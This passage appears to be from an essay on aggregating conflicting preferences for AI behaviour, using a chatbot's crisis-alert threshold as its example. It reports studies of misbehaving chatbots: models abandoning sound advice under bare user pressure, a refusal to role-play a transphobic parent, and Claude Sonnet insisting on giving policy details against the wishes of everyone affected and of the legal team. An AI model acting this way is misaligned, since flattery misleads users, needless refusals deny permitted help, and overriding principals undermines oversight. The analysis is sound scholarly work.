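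The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can fully escape this kind of problem. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it lets no one person dictate the result. Libert and colleagues cite results of this kind as limits on value alignment. The theorem applies to methods that use only rankings, so it doesn't make every compromise unfair. A method that also counts how strongly people feel can avoid it, but then someone has to compare Ruth's strength of feeling with Daniel's, and both have a reason to exaggerate.

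AI companies already combine preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to score well on those predictions. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) argue that this single score hides too much. They analyzed the instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote for an ideal AI system. Forty-nine percent asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. Even among those who asked for truthfulness, some meant expert consensus, while others stressed that they wanted knowledge even if it is unpopular or politically incorrect.

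People disagreed more openly about safety restrictions. About 11 percent mentioned them, of whom 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent objected. One objector had wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the chatbot refused to play the parent. Only 2 percent of respondents asked for privacy, but others may want it too without having mentioned it, since people wrote a few sentences about whatever came to mind.

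Many respondents also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request. A choice between two replies can't record that distinction. It may be the most useful thing they said, because two people who want opposite things can both accept a default that each can change.

### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment tries to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) summarizes three forms of it that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. An Overton-pluralistic system presents the range of reasonable views. A steerable system adapts to a chosen view. A distributional system gives each view as often as people in a given population hold it.

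Presenting the range of reasonable views works well for giving advice. If a woman asks whether she should tell her brother's wife that he has talked about suicide, a chatbot can explain why some people would tell her at once and others would speak to him first. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. The method also can't settle whether the chatbot itself should send an alert, because the chatbot must either send it or not.

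Matching the distribution gives an answer, but a poor one. When the danger is 4 percent, one of the three groups wants an alert, so the system would alert in a third of such conversations. At 15 percent, two groups want an alert, so it would alert in two-thirds of them. The system would then sometimes alert about a person at 4 percent danger and ignore another at 15 percent, which no single ratio can justify if the stakes are the same. Imitating a divided public makes sense for a system that predicts survey answers, but chance should not decide whether a system sends an alert about a person in danger.

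Current models may be unable to imitate a divided public coherently. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a model's varied answers could come from a mixture of consistent rankings, as they would if the model were drawing on the views of different people. Only 13 of the 60 sets of answers passed.

Steering is more promising. Lee and colleagues had models first select the moral considerations that suited a situation and a culture, then reason from them in the user's language. Combined with extra training, this raised scores on their six-language test by an average of 3.7 points out of 100, and by 12.9 points for one model in Malay. In the test, models judge what a described character would find acceptable given that character's values. It therefore measures whether a model can follow a stated view, but not whether the view is right or whether a real user from that culture shares it.

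### When adapting becomes flattery

A system that adapts to each user may tell everyone they are right. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this with conversations in which a user asks for advice, then insists on their view without giving any new reason. In one example, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The chatbot warns against it, the user says they have done their research, and the chatbot agrees that the plan makes sense.

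Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73 percent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81 percent of 100. Human coders judged that only 18 percent of Claude's revisions and 11 percent of GPT-4o's were justified by a proper reason. The coders counted doubtful cases as giving in, so the true shares of justified revisions may be higher, though the paper calls its figures upper bounds, apparently by mistake. Newer models may also do better. Even so, a chatbot that gives in this easily could claim to respect every user's values while only repeating their latest message.

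When a user disputes an alert, the system should distinguish new information from pressure. If the user says that the worrying passage comes from a novel and pastes in the surrounding chapter, danger is less likely and the system should reconsider. If the user only says "you're overreacting," the probability of danger has hardly changed. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that people will disagree over what counts as a good reason, but people can tell information from pressure without agreeing much about values.

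The same point applies to the chatbots that stopped recommending help after one refusal. Respecting a view that someone chose while calm differs from yielding to whatever they say in a crisis. A user who has asked a chatbot never to push crisis lines has chosen how it should treat them, whereas a user who says "no thanks" once may only be hesitating.

### Weighing moral theories by their credibility

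An engineer might not want to give every opinion an equal vote, since some moral views seem more plausible than others. One way to evaluate an option under moral uncertainty is to assign each moral theory a probability of being correct, multiply that by the option's value under that theory, and add up the results.

Suppose that the engineer gives Ruth's weights a probability q of being correct and Daniel's 1 − q. At a 4 percent risk, Ruth's weights make an alert worth 3C and Daniel's make it worth −0.6C, where C is the harm of a false alarm. An alert is better than silence when

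3q − 0.6(1 − q) > 0

which means that q is above one-sixth. If the engineer is evenly divided between them, the chatbot should alert.

This result assumes that a false alarm is equally bad on both views and that they differ only about the benefit of an alert. We could instead assume that they agree about the benefit, B, and differ about the harm. Then Ruth's weights make the alert worth 0.030B and Daniel's make it worth −0.067B, so q has to be above about 69 percent to justify an alert. An engineer evenly divided between the two views should now stay silent, even though neither Ruth nor Daniel has changed their mind about the right ratio. The recommendation changes because the method needs a common scale for rival theories, and neither theory supplies one.

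Absolute rules make the problem worse. If betraying a confidence is infinitely bad under one theory, even a tiny probability that the theory is correct outweighs everything else. The engineer could avoid this by acting on the most credible theory, but would then ignore a theory with a 49 percent chance of being correct if another had a 51 percent chance.

Yaacov objects for a different reason. He thinks several moral considerations can be valid at once, so there may be no single correct theory to be uncertain about. Whether or not he's right, weighing theories is most useful as a check. If an alert is better on either scale, under every set of probabilities the engineer takes seriously, the engineer doesn't need to choose a theory first.

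### A shared minimum with personal settings

Yaacov proposes a universal minimum that rules out what is morally impermissible, above which communities can weigh the remaining considerations differently. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) adds a role for the individual. It distinguishes guidance that users authorize to help them live up to their own longer-term goals from goals that someone else imposes on them. It also calls for many legitimate bodies to oversee AI systems instead of one.

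In the alert case, the minimum could require a chatbot to offer crisis resources, explain beforehand who might learn what, and have a person check any message to an outsider. Adults could then choose whom to alert and the level of risk that triggers an alert. OpenAI's Trusted Contact already lets them choose the person but not the threshold.

People also disagree about the minimum. Someone who thinks a confidant must never reveal a secret will reject any compulsory report. A minimum limited to what everyone accepts would not settle the hard cases, though it would still be worth having. When Libert and colleagues tested cases in which everyone affected preferred the same option and the people in charge had approved it, some models still chose the other one. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet insisted on giving details after the legal team had found errors in them and the customer had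 asked to read the policy instead.

Across the three groups, a fixed threshold of 10 percent gives one-third of users the threshold they want. If 10 percent is instead a default that users can change in their personal settings, and half of the other users change it, two-thirds get the threshold they want. Users who never open the settings are no worse off than under the fixed rule. The table compares the methods at two levels of danger.

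| Method | At 4 percent | At 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Median threshold (10 percent) | silent | alerts |
| Mean threshold (17 percent) | silent | silent |
| Mean ratio (2.7 percent) | alerts | alerts |
| Matching the distribution | alerts one time in three | alerts two times in three |
| Personal settings, if everyone sets one | alerts for the 1 percent group | alerts for the 1 and 10 percent groups |

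When the danger is to the user, personal settings work because one user's choice doesn't prevent another from choosing differently. The user also bears most of the harm from a mistake in either direction. Relatives are affected too, but giving them a say over the setting can lead to a paradox that the economist Amartya Sen described in 1970.

Suppose a family can turn on alerts for a mother's account, her daughter's account or neither. The mother's first choice is alerts on her daughter's account, then on her own, then no alerts. The daughter's first choice is no alerts, then alerts on her own account, then on her mother's. Both therefore prefer alerts on the daughter's account to alerts on the mother's. But if each may decide about her own account, the mother would choose alerts on hers over no alerts, and the daughter would choose no alerts over alerts on hers, so every option loses to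 another. One way out is a personal setting, which disregards what people want for someone else's account.

Personal settings need some limits. A contact should know what they are agreeing to, since a user who sets the threshold at 1 percent could send them up to 99 false alarms for each real danger. A user in crisis might switch the alerts off. The company could delay that change for a few days but let the user replace the contact with a counselor immediately, in case the contact has become abusive. Teenagers would still need a common rule, because a 13-year-old probably can't consent to the risks of a 40 percent threshold.

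Personal settings fail when the danger is to someone else. Suppose a man wants a reporting threshold of 40 percent, and the former partner he is writing about wants 1 percent. If there is a 15 percent chance that he will attack her, the company can't follow both settings, because his rules out a report and hers requires one. Following his would let the person who poses the danger decide how much protection she gets, but following hers would let anyone who is frightened enough expose other people's conversations.

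So the company needs one threshold for danger to others, and people who disagree need a fair way to choose it. The median of 10 percent is reasonable, because a majority would prefer it to any alternative and no group can move it by exaggerating. But the median depends on who votes. If only the chatbot's users vote, the former partner may have no say, because she might not be one.
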